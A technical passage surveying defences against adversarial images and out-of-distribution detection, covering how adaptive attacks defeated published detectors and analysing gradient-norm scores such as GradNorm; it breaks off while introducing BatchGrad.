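Noise tests can miss an altered image that lies deep inside the region of the wrong class, where noise has little effect. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a test of whether a small change in the right direction alters the network's classification. Such a change is enough to make the network misclassify ordinary images, even though they withstand random noise.

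Both can be true because images have many dimensions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 1/55 of its length along any given direction. Random noise must therefore be about 55 times as long as a step aimed in an adversarial direction to move the image equally far that way. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the factor is about 388.

The detector of Yu and colleagues accepts an image only if it passes both tests:

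1. Gaussian noise must change the predicted probabilities by less than a threshold, $\lVert p(x)-p(x+\eta)\rVert_1<t_1$.
2. A gradient-based attack on the image must change its predicted class within a set number of steps. The detector runs this attack itself, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class.

The second test roughly measures the distance to the decision boundary, like the ratio of margin to slope in the previous section. Here a long distance is suspicious. In the one-input ReLU example, this test would correctly flag the point at 100, which looked familiar when judged by the probability Jacobian.

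On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the combined detector caught 97.6% and 98.1% of images from two attacks that were not designed to evade it, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Against attacks that Yu and colleagues designed to pass the detector's tests, with changes of up to 0.1, the lowest detection rate was 49% at 20% false alarms and 26.4% at 10%. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 37.4% and 18.7%. Yu and colleagues recommend against using the detector where its two assumptions fail, as happens on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet network, and images with fewer dimensions tend to lie further from a decision boundary.

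The second test also takes time, because the detector must attack every image it receives. Checking an ordinary image took about five seconds.

### What happened when attackers knew the detector

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker may not know that a detector exists, may know its type but not its trained weights, or may know everything. They evaluated ten detectors from seven papers, and informed attackers evaded all ten. Five detectors made the network no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six performed much worse than expected even against a strong attack not designed to evade them.

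One of the ten detectors was trained to recognise adversarial digits as an extra class, and it caught 98.5% of those made by an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know about it succeeded every time, with changes to the digits that were only 10% larger on average. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties people had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

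Within months, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed the same problem in an early version of feature squeezing that combined rounding and median smoothing. They took 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for every image the network had classified correctly, they found an altered version that fooled both the network and the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector on average rated the altered images as less suspicious than the originals, with a score of 0.168 against 0.225. The average Euclidean size of the change was 0.60, compared with 0.21 for a network without squeezing.

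Xu and colleagues replied with a test on MNIST using their newer detector, whose threshold was about a hundred times lower. With no limit on pixel changes and any wrong class counted as a success, the attack of He and colleagues now succeeded on 68% of images. With changes limited to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for digits, it succeeded on only 1%. Choosing the rounding cutoff at random lowered the success rate without that limit from 68% to 17%, but the rate rose back to 46.5% when the attack allowed for several possible cutoffs.

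The reply's point about size limits is fair, but the reply covers only one attack on the easiest dataset. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion. Yu and colleagues later tested feature squeezing on photographs and found that it gave almost no protection against informed attackers.

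Attacks defeated the noise-response test just as quickly. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) reproduced its high detection rates on CIFAR-10 with a residual network. They then found adversarial images whose logits looked like those of ordinary images, with and without noise. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected at most 2.2% of them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used the test's original code and reduced detection to 0% without changing any pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They also defeated the two-sided test, reducing the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to below 1% while the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

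The table gives detection rates in percent. In the last three rows, the earlier result already comes from the defenders' own attempt at an adaptive attack.

| Detector | Data | Earlier result | False alarms in the earlier result | Under a later or adapted attack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 10 | 0.8 | Yu and colleagues |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 67.2 | 10 | 0.2 | Yu and colleagues |
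| Noise response | CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 5 | 2.2 | Hosseini and colleagues |
| Noise response | CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 4.5 | 0 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Two-sided test | CIFAR-10 | 37.4 | 20 | 0 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Two-sided test | ImageNet | 49.0 | 20 | 0 | Tramèr and colleagues |

Retraining didn't protect against adaptive attacks either. Hosseini and colleagues trained a small network to recognise their adversarial images from the clean and noisy logits, and it detected 62.7% of them. When they adapted the attack to this detector, detection fell to 1.7%. They then alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it for 25 rounds. The final version detected 83.1% of the original adversarial images, but only 2.9% of those from a new attack adapted to it.

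### A detector is one more condition to satisfy

Without a detector, an attacker needs an image close to the original that the network misclassifies. With a detector, the image must also satisfy $s(x')\le t$, where $s$ is the detector's suspicion score and $t$ its threshold. The defence works only if no image near the original meets all these conditions, or if such images are too hard to find. A detection rate of 99% against attackers who ignored the detector is weak evidence of this, because they had no reason to search for images the detector accepts.

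The noise-response test shows how misleading such a rate can be. Its statistic compares the margin before and after noise is added, so it is large if the network is unusually confident before the noise or if noise easily changes the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the common attacks produce one or the other, since some maximize confidence and others stop just across the decision boundary. The test detects these traits of particular attacks, so it can miss a misclassified image with ordinary confidence and stability.

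Combining detectors helps only if the images that evade one tend to be caught by another. He et al. combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10 and still evaded them all. The change needed grew from 0.11 to 0.18 but was still imperceptible. The attack succeeded partly because 96% of the images made to evade one of the three detectors also evaded another, which measures the density of the features, though only 21% of the images made to evade the density detector also evaded the first.

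Yu and colleagues had this objection in mind when they chose tests with conflicting requirements. Moving an image deep into the wrong class makes it stable under noise but puts it far from the boundary, and moving it back towards the boundary makes it sensitive to noise. Passing both tests should therefore be harder for the attacker than passing two similar ones, and their results seemed to confirm this. The table shows detection rates in percent on ImageNet, at a 20% false alarm rate, for one attack with three step sizes.

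| Test | Small steps | Medium steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 58.5 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Distance to a chosen class | 20.5 | 64.9 | 72.4 |
| All tests combined | 49.4 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

As the attack became better at passing the noise test, it became worse at passing the distance test. But this trade-off occurred within one search method, so it doesn't prove that images passing both tests are rare. Most ordinary images pass both, including ordinary images of the wrong class. The tests measure only how the network behaves around an image, so they can't reject an altered image of a dog if the network behaves around it as it does around a real image of a cat. Tramèr and colleagues found such images with a simpler search.

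Tramèr and colleagues also found a flaw in how the detector measures distance. It counts gradient steps, but it made each step proportional to the size of the gradient, whereas the standard attack uses only the sign. Because of saturation, the gradient can shrink to 0.00001 or less when the network is confident, so an image can need many steps even if the boundary is close. They think the detector would probably have worked better with standard steps. They defeated the published detector, but a better distance measure might still make the two tests harder to pass together.

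Nearly all of the thirteen defences they examined had come with an adaptive evaluation, but all thirteen did worse under the new one. One detector remained partly robust. It used a separate network for each class, adversarially trained to reject altered images of other classes. At 5% false alarms, its accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Even 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector.

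### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely test new detectors against attacks on the detector itself. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under an attack with full access to the classifier and detector, the detector alone gave a robust accuracy of 20.7% to 23.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. Robust accuracy is roughly the share of attacked images that are either classified correctly or flagged by the detector. This is better than the near-zero results for the older detectors, but most attacks still succeeded.

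The same work also runs an attack that doesn't use gradients. A defence can appear strong just because its gradients are zero or erratic, which stops a gradient-based search without removing the adversarial images. Rounding to fewer brightness levels has this effect. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, likewise uses attacks that target both the classifier and the detector as its final test.

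*Learning to Verify* (2026) adds that detection can remain as difficult as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed. Suppose a detector accepts every ordinary image and rejects every misclassified image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one. Any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of an ordinary photograph of a dog can then be classified by searching within $\varepsilon/2$ of that image for one the detector accepts, and outputting the accepted image's class. The search can always succeed because the original photograph is in range. Any image it finds lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so its class must be "dog".

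A perfect detector for changes of size $\varepsilon$ thus yields a perfect classifier for changes of size $\varepsilon/2$, although the search may take impossibly long. Researchers have tried for years to build robust classifiers, with limited success. We should therefore be as suspicious of a low-compute test that seems to solve detection as of one that seems to solve robust classification.

### Fooling OOD detectors, and certified detection

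An attacker can also start from an unfamiliar image and try to make an OOD detector accept it. The softmax and energy scores are not especially hard to attack, since both have gradients with respect to the pixels. Even ODIN's small shift raises the confidence on unfamiliar images. In the two-class linear model from the first section, point A has a confidence of 0.731. If the threshold is 0.75, the detector flags A but accepts the point (1.1, 0.9), where the confidence is 0.786. Adversarial training on familiar images, as discussed for PRO, doesn't remove this weakness.

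Along with their proof about ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that searches near noise images for the point where the network is most confident and trains the network to be less confident there. The search may miss that point, so the method doesn't guarantee low confidence near noise images.

A *certified* detector replaces the search with a proof. In the linear model, the margin is $2x_1-x_2$, so changing each input by at most 0.1 can raise it by at most 0.3. Within that distance of A, the confidence can't exceed 0.786, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 will flag every point.

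For deep networks, interval bound propagation extends this calculation from layer to layer. It tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take and ends with an upper limit on the confidence. The limit is valid but often loose, because the method does not account for how units depend on each other. If two units both equal an input between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over the layers of an ordinary network until the limit is useless.

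Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore trained networks to keep the limit low around a set of OOD images. They obtained useful guarantees for other OOD datasets too, without losing much classification accuracy.

A certificate covers only changes up to a chosen size around an unfamiliar starting image. It doesn't protect against an altered image of a dog, since the network should remain confident near a real one. The certified limit on confidence also can't be lower than the confidence at the starting image. If the network confidently mistakes an unaltered apple for a familiar object, the limit must be high too, so the guarantee is weakest for near-OOD images.

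## Norms of parameter gradients

The scores described so far depend on how a network's output reacts to changes in the image. Another group of detectors leaves the image alone and measures how far the weights would move if training continued on it. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights $\theta$ to

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)$$

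so the length of the step is $\eta$ times the norm of the parameter gradient. The detector computes this norm but never takes the step. The idea is that a trained network has already adapted to images like those in its training data, so one more of them should hardly change the weights.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ needs a label $y$, but the true label is unknown at test time. Trying every label takes one backward pass per class, and the designer must still decide how to combine the results. Most detectors instead use one fixed rule to choose the target.

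### How the target decides the sign

For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss, the target enters the gradient in only one place:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_\theta f_k(x)$$

Each logit's gradient is weighted by the difference between the predicted probability $p_k$ and the target $y_k$. The table extends the two-class comparison from the first section to a ten-class network. It gives, for each target, the sum of the absolute differences, assuming the nine other classes share the remaining probability equally.

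| Confidence | Predicted class as target | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.78 |

The two columns always add up to 1.8, so they rank images in opposite orders. If the network is more confident on familiar images, their gradients will tend to be smaller with the predicted class as the target and larger with a uniform target. Whether familiar images have smaller or larger gradients than unfamiliar ones therefore follows from the choice of loss and gives no new information about unfamiliar images.

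*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) applies an earlier paper's idea, using the network's own prediction as the target, to networks that locate objects in images. It assumes that an optimally trained network makes correct predictions with maximal confidence, which would leave almost no gradient. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) argues theoretically that gradients often approach zero near familiar inputs if the network is complex enough and has unlimited training data. Small gradients on familiar inputs help only if unfamiliar inputs have larger ones, which is not the case when a network confidently mistakes an unfamiliar object, such as an apple, for a known one.

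### Lee and AlRegib's second classifier

Lee and AlRegib chose a target that marks every class as correct. They call it a confounding label because no training example had such a label. Suppose a network was trained to classify dogs and horses, and the target is a new label such as "car". For a photograph of a dog, they argue, the network already has suitable features and would only need to connect them to the new label. For an unfamiliar image, it would also need to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

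Their loss doesn't guarantee this. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, usually by passing each logit through its own sigmoid function $\sigma$. With every class marked as correct, the derivative for class $k$ is $(\sigma(f_k)-1)/N$, which has the largest absolute value when the logit is very negative. For example, if a dog image has one logit of 10 and nine of −2, and an unfamiliar image has one of 2 and nine of 0, the absolute derivatives sum to 0.79 for the dog and 0.46 for the unfamiliar image, the opposite of the expected order. Subtracting 5 from every logit changes the sums to 0.90 and 0.99 and restores the expected order. The softmax loss is the same before and after this subtraction, so ordinary softmax training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits.

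The evidence that unfamiliar images produce larger gradients is thus empirical. Lee and AlRegib trained a residual network on handwritten digits and tested it on images of house numbers and three sets of colour photographs. The squared gradient norms were much larger for these images than for the digits, while the loss values overlapped. However, all four comparisons are far-OOD.

Lee and AlRegib's detector computes a squared gradient norm for each set of weights and biases in the network and collects these norms in a vector. A small second classifier then learns to separate the vectors of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones, so the detector needs no threshold on the norm itself. Lee and AlRegib trained this classifier on 40% of the vectors from both the familiar and the unfamiliar dataset, used another 40% for validation and tested on the rest. The classifier therefore learned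 from examples of the kind of images it had to detect, and it could learn whether larger or smaller norms indicated an unfamiliar image.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Lee and AlRegib report an AUROC for the gradient detector of 99.8% on house numbers, 99.9% on LSUN scenes and 93.2% on TinyImageNet. The Mahalanobis detector, using its pixel shift and combining several layers, reached 97.1%, 99.9% and 99.7% on the same three datasets. For traffic signs seen through a dirty lens, the gradient detector's AUROC rose from 51.2% at the mildest level to 98.7% at the most severe.

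Huang and colleagues later tested the method on ImageNet, training the second classifier on random noise instead of the OOD datasets. The method's FPR95 averaged 70.2% over four sets of unfamiliar images, though on textures it was only 43.4%, lower than their own detector's. The near-perfect results of 2020 are therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on unfamiliar images that nobody had collected in advance.

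### GradNorm's algorithm

GradNorm, the detector of Huang and colleagues, has no second classifier and uses the gradient norm itself as the score.

1. Run the network and compute the softmax probabilities $p$ at $T=1$.
2. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $u$ and $p$, which measures how far the prediction is from an even split:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)=-\frac1N\sum_k\log p_k-\log N$$

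3. Differentiate it with respect to the last layer's weight matrix $W$.
4. Add up the absolute values of the derivatives, and accept the image as familiar if the sum reaches the threshold:

$$S(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial W}\right\rVert_1$$

The gradient in the third step equals the average of the cross-entropy gradients for all $N$ possible labels. When the network assigns every label the same probability, these gradients cancel and the score is zero. When a ten-class network assigns 99% probability to "dog", a gradient step on any of the other nine labels would lower the dog logit, while a step on "dog" would raise it very slightly. The average derivative for that logit is 0.89, so the score is large.

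### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images showed plants and animals (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures, all from classes outside ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| OOD images | Softmax | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.7 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 96.3 | 50.0 |
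| SUN | 80.0 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 88.4 | 46.5 |
| Places | 81.4 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 89.8 | 60.9 |
| Textures | 82.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 52.2 | 61.4 |
| Average | 77.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 81.7 | 54.7 |

GradNorm's average FPR95 was 16 points below that of the energy score, the best of the other detectors. Average AUROC improved less, from 82.7% to 86.3%. On a second architecture, DenseNet-121, GradNorm cut FPR95 from 51.3% to 41.0% but raised AUROC by less than a point.

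GradNorm also had the best averages on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it was not the best on every dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its FPR95 on house numbers was 17.8%, compared with 49.8% for the energy score. On photographs of scenes, its AUROC was lower than the plain softmax score's, at 85.2% compared with 86.0% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and 66.0% compared with 69.1% with CIFAR-100.

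### Which layer, target and norm

The choice of layer mattered a great deal. These are averages over the four OOD datasets for ImageNet, in percent.

| Weights used | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Second block | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| Third block | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| Fourth block | 65.1 | 85.1 |
| All layers | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| Last layer only | 54.7 | 86.3 |

With all layers, GradNorm was barely better than the energy score in FPR95 and slightly worse in AUROC. It worked best with the last layer alone. There, the derivative for the weight from feature $j$ to class $k$ is $h_j(p_k-1/N)$, and the forward pass has already computed both factors, so the score needs no backward pass and adds very little compute. But this version contains no information about how the earlier layers would have to change to learn new features, which was Lee and AlRegib's reason for looking at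 gradients. The weaker result with all layers doesn't prove that the earlier layers are useless, because a plain sum over all weights lets the layers with the most weights dominate.

Replacing the uniform target with the predicted class made detection much worse, even after Huang and colleagues reversed the sign. On SUN, FPR95 rose by 48 points to about 95%, compared with 80% for the softmax score. The factor $h_j$ probably explains the worse result, because under equal sharing the gaps between prediction and target would, on their own, give the same ranking for both targets once the sign is reversed. Familiar images tended to have larger features in this network, which widens the difference between their gradients and those of unfamiliar images when the target is uniform, but narrows it when the target is the predicted class.

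The L1 norm gave the lowest average FPR95, 54.7%, compared with 76.8% for the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Huang and colleagues suggest that the L1 norm uses all components equally, while higher norms emphasise the largest. This may matter on ImageNet because it has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. Suppose the network gives one breed a probability of 0.9, or two breeds 0.45 each, and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The gaps $p_k-1/N$ have an L1 norm of 1.80 in both cases, but their L2 norm falls from 0.90 to 0.64. A familiar dog that resembles two breeds would therefore get a lower L2 score and be more likely to be flagged as out-of-distribution.

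The L1 norm was not the best on every dataset. On textures, a norm with exponent 0.8 gave an FPR95 of 33.4%, against 61.4% for L1. A temperature of $T=1$ gave the best average FPR95, but $T=2$ lowered FPR95 on SUN from 46.5% to 41.0%. Very high temperatures, which had helped ODIN, raised GradNorm's average FPR95 to 70.9%.

GradNorm requires choosing a layer, a norm and a temperature, although Huang and colleagues describe it as free of hyperparameters. They compared the options on the same four datasets they used for the main result. Choosing L1 over L2 changed the average FPR95 by 22 points, more than GradNorm's lead over the energy score.

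### Larger models and transformers

GradNorm did worse on larger networks. In a separate comparison of five ImageNet models, FPR95 was 56.9% for the smallest, 55.8% for the next and 66.2% for the largest. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many parameters make the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. They didn't report results for the other detectors at these sizes, so the decline may not be specific to GradNorm.

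GradNorm could work less well on vision transformers, which usually normalise the features just before the last layer. *GEODE* (2026) notes that this makes the feature norm nearly constant across inputs. The last-layer gradient would then vary mostly with the predicted probabilities, and GradNorm would no longer benefit from the larger feature norms of familiar images.

### Another score called GradNorm

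Some later work uses the same name for a different quantity. In an appendix, Jaziri and colleagues define GradNorm as

$$o(x)=\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell(\hat y\mid x)\rVert_2$$

and credit it to Huang and colleagues. This is an input gradient, with the predicted class as the target, and a larger value suggests an unfamiliar image. The original uses a parameter gradient and a uniform target, and a larger value suggests a familiar one. *DAVIS* (2026) still describes the original version.

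The two scores have opposite signs but can still agree about an image. In the linear model from the first section, both treat the more confident point B as more familiar. Using one score's sign for the other reverses the ranking, which turns an AUROC of 80% into 20%. Here, "GradNorm" means the original score.

### Later uses on text

Parameter gradients have since spread to models that don't classify images, often with larger norms again signalling unfamiliar inputs. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* gives one justification for this sign in language models. If the weights are uncertain, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $g$ is the gradient of the prediction, then to first order the prediction has variance

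$$g^{\top}\Sigma g=\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert_2^2\quad\text{when}\quad\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$$

The squared norm of the gradient measures uncertainty if every weight is equally uncertain and their errors are independent. Both are strong assumptions for a network with billions of weights.

*When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (Ko, Kim et al., 2025) uses gradient norms to detect OOD documents in search. A dense retriever turns documents and queries into vectors and returns the documents closest to a query. To test a new document before anyone has searched for it, the paper's method, GradNormIR, treats the document as a query. It builds the target from the retriever's own ranking, with the nearest other documents as correct answers and similar but lower-ranked ones as wrong answers. It also randomly masks a small part of the document's representation, so that an unstable representation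 leads to poor choices and a larger gradient. A document counts as OOD if its gradient norm is above the average for 3,000 documents from data used to train the retriever.

The test checked whether relevant queries failed to retrieve the flagged documents in their top 100 results. With BGE, one of four transformer-based retrievers, queries retrieved about 73% of all documents but only 65% of flagged ones. The drop was four to five percentage points for the other three retrievers. It also varied by collection. With BGE, the rate fell from 59.7% to 31.5% on DBPedia, an encyclopaedic collection, but stayed at 99.7% on a collection of Quora questions. GradNormIR beat the three alternatives on average, but most of the documents it flagged were still easy to find.

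The missing label is less of a problem for language models, because each word in a text serves as the label for the words before it. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The researchers first trained a language model on unseen books for seven passes, and the average weight update shrank as the books became familiar. Their detector reached an AUROC of 90% to 99% across four datasets and five models, compared with 22% to 74% for scoring texts by how well the model predicted them.

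These figures don't measure how well the norm works alone. The detector extracts eight numbers from each gradient matrix, including where the largest entries lie and how concentrated they are, and passes them to a classifier trained on labelled examples. The task also differs from OOD detection because an unseen text counts as unfamiliar even if it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

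Gradient norms also vary with a text's length and vocabulary, whether or not the text is familiar. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) therefore discards the norm and uses only the gradient's direction to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly.

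## Whether gradient norms measure more than feature size and confidence

GradNorm works best on the last layer alone, where the forward pass already supplies everything needed to compute the gradient. The score is then the product of the size of the features and a measure of confidence. Huang and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the gradient combines information that other scores use separately. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) reply in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that these two factors account for all of GradNorm's performance and the gradient is unnecessary.

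### Splitting the score in two

At $T=1$, each last-layer weight has the derivative $h_j(p_k-1/N)$, a feature times the gap between a predicted probability and an even split. The gradient is therefore an outer product, a matrix of all these products:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial W}=h\,(p-u)^{\top}$$

The sum of the absolute values then separates into two sums:

$$S(x)=\sum_j\sum_k|h_j|\left|p_k-\tfrac1N\right|=\underbrace{\lVert h\rVert_1}_{U}\;\underbrace{\sum_k\left|p_k-\tfrac1N\right|}_{V}$$

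Suppose a four-class network gives an image the features (1, 2, 0) and the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The gaps are 0.45 for the first class and −0.15 for each of the others, and the gradient is as follows.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of 1 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Feature of 2 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Feature of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

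The absolute values add up to 2.7, which is $U=3$ times $V=0.9$. An image with features (1, 1, 0) and probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. With features (4, 5, 0) and the same probabilities, it would score 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, so GradNorm gives the same score to this unconfident prediction with large features as to the confident one with small features.

$V$ is closely related to the softmax score. Igoe and colleagues note that it is twice the total variation distance between the prediction and the uniform distribution. If only the predicted class has a probability above $1/N$, then $V=2(p_{\hat y}-1/N)$, which ranks images exactly as the softmax score does. With 1,000 classes, $1/N$ is only 0.001, so several classes often exceed it, and $V$ is then twice the sum of their excesses over $1/N$.

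Feature size also affects confidence. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) writes the logits, ignoring the bias, as the length of the feature vector times the logits of a unit vector in the same direction. Doubling the features therefore doubles the logits, which has the same effect on confidence as halving the temperature. For example, if the logits go from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Larger features thus raise GradNorm directly through $U$ and usually also through $V$.

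### What each factor contributes

Huang and colleagues tested both factors separately on their ImageNet network. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| OOD images | $U$ alone | $V$ alone | Product (GradNorm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 77.8 | 66.1 | 50.0 |
| SUN | 61.9 | 69.5 | 46.5 |
| Places | 76.4 | 76.0 | 60.9 |
| Textures | 67.8 | 81.1 | 61.4 |
| Average | 71.0 | 73.2 | 54.7 |

The product was better than either factor on all four datasets, with an average AUROC of 86.3%, compared with 74.7% for $U$ and 81.7% for $V$. Multiplying helps when the factors fail on different images. $U$ lowers the score of an unfamiliar image that has weak features but a confident prediction, and $V$ lowers the score of one that has strong features but an ambiguous prediction.

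Huang and colleagues' temperature tests fit this account. At $T=0.0625$ almost every prediction is saturated, so $V$ is nearly the same for every image and GradNorm can rank images only by $U$. GradNorm's FPR95 was 71.0% and its AUROC was 74.7%, the same as for $U$ alone.

They attribute the weaker results at high temperatures to $V$ shrinking towards zero. But shrinking every image's $V$ by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking. For large $T$, $V$ is approximately the average absolute distance of the logits from their mean, divided by $T$. All 1,000 logits are then weighted equally, whereas at $T=1$ the softmax emphasises the few largest. The loss of that emphasis is a more likely reason for the decline.

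The ablation shows that feature size and confidence are useful together, but it doesn't show that a detector needs gradients to combine them. Huang and colleagues also report that GradNorm works better than using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the score, and they attribute the improvement to the gradient space. But the divergence depends only on the probabilities and not on the feature norm $U$, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of gradients from the benefit of adding $U$.

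### The same factors without a gradient

Igoe and colleagues multiplied the feature norm by other measures of confidence. They used the same ImageNet benchmark and network as Huang and colleagues, and three small networks, one each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. For each small network, the other two datasets served as unfamiliar inputs, giving six pairs of datasets. The table shows average AUROC in percent.

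| Measure of confidence | Six small pairs, alone | Six small pairs, times $U$ | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 93.2 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy score | 91.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| GradNorm's $V$ | 93.5 | 90.6 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Multiplying the last row by $U$ gives GradNorm. On the small pairs, $V$ alone beat GradNorm on average, and so did the plain softmax score, which involves no gradient. On ImageNet, the feature norm times the energy score, which also involves no gradient, beat GradNorm on all four OOD datasets.

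The ImageNet result is stronger evidence than the six small pairs, which share only three networks and include no near-OOD pair such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Two of the six pair handwritten digits with house numbers, which show the same ten digits, so they arguably involve only covariate shift. $V$ alone did better than GradNorm on five of the six pairs. On the sixth, the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, multiplying $V$ by $U$ raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%.

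Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't affect the training loss or GradNorm, but it can change how the energy product ranks images. Suppose one image has a feature norm of 4 and an energy score of 10, and another has 5 and 7. Their products are 40 and 35. Adding 10 to every logit makes the products 80 and 85, which reverses the order. The energy product could therefore work less well on another network of equal accuracy.

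Igoe and colleagues also varied the norm. Of 48 combinations on ImageNet, the energy score multiplied by a feature norm with exponent 0.3 had the highest average AUROC, 91.7%. They chose it on the test data and say that the comparison is not exactly fair. The 87.9% figure didn't depend on this search, although the L1 norm had performed best for Huang and colleagues on the same four datasets.

### ExGrad

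To see whether GradNorm's particular loss matters, Igoe and colleagues designed another gradient score, ExGrad. It draws the label from the network's own prediction instead of a uniform distribution, and it averages the norms of the gradients instead of taking the norm of their average:

$$S_{\mathrm{EG}}(x)=\sum_k p_k\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_k\rVert_1$$

For the last layer, this score also factorises. If the label is class $k$, the gap for that class is $1-p_k$, and the gaps for all the others add up to $1-p_k$ as well. The gradient's L1 norm is therefore $2(1-p_k)\lVert h\rVert_1$, and averaging over the labels gives

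$$S_{\mathrm{EG}}(x)=2\,\lVert h\rVert_1\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

The sum falls as confidence rises, so a small ExGrad score suggests a familiar image. But familiar images tend to have larger features, which raise the score, and the two effects can cancel. The image with features (1, 2, 0) and a confidence of 0.7 has an ExGrad score of 2 × 3 × 0.48 = 2.88. The one with features (1, 1, 0) and a confidence of 0.4 has the same score, 2 × 2 × 0.72 = 2.88, although their GradNorm scores are 2.7 and 0.6.

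On the six small pairs, ExGrad's average AUROC was 92.5%, higher than GradNorm's 90.6%. On ImageNet it fell to 69.4%, well below the 79.9% for its confidence term alone. Igoe and colleagues were unsure why, but suspected the large number of classes. A simpler explanation is that feature size and confidence conflict, since larger features helped detection on ImageNet but mostly hurt it on the small pairs.

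They also multiplied the feature norm by one minus ExGrad's sum. This factor rises with confidence, so the conflict should disappear. Yet the ImageNet AUROC was only 74.8%, and the result on each of the four datasets was within half a point of what Huang and colleagues had measured for $U$ alone. The confidence term therefore seems to have had almost no effect on the product. This would happen if the term was scaled so that it barely varied, for example by averaging over the 1,000 classes instead of summing. Such choices can change the ranking by the product even when they don't change the ranking by either factor alone.

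### Testing whether the network would need new features

Lee and AlRegib attribute large gradients to the network's need to learn new features. Igoe and colleagues also tested this explanation, which they call the feature-extraction hypothesis. They object that a gradient step on a single image doesn't require the network to learn anything general, since the step could change the prediction for that image regardless of its effect on others.

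They therefore designed BatchGrad, which adds one labelled training image $x_i$ from each class to the loss:

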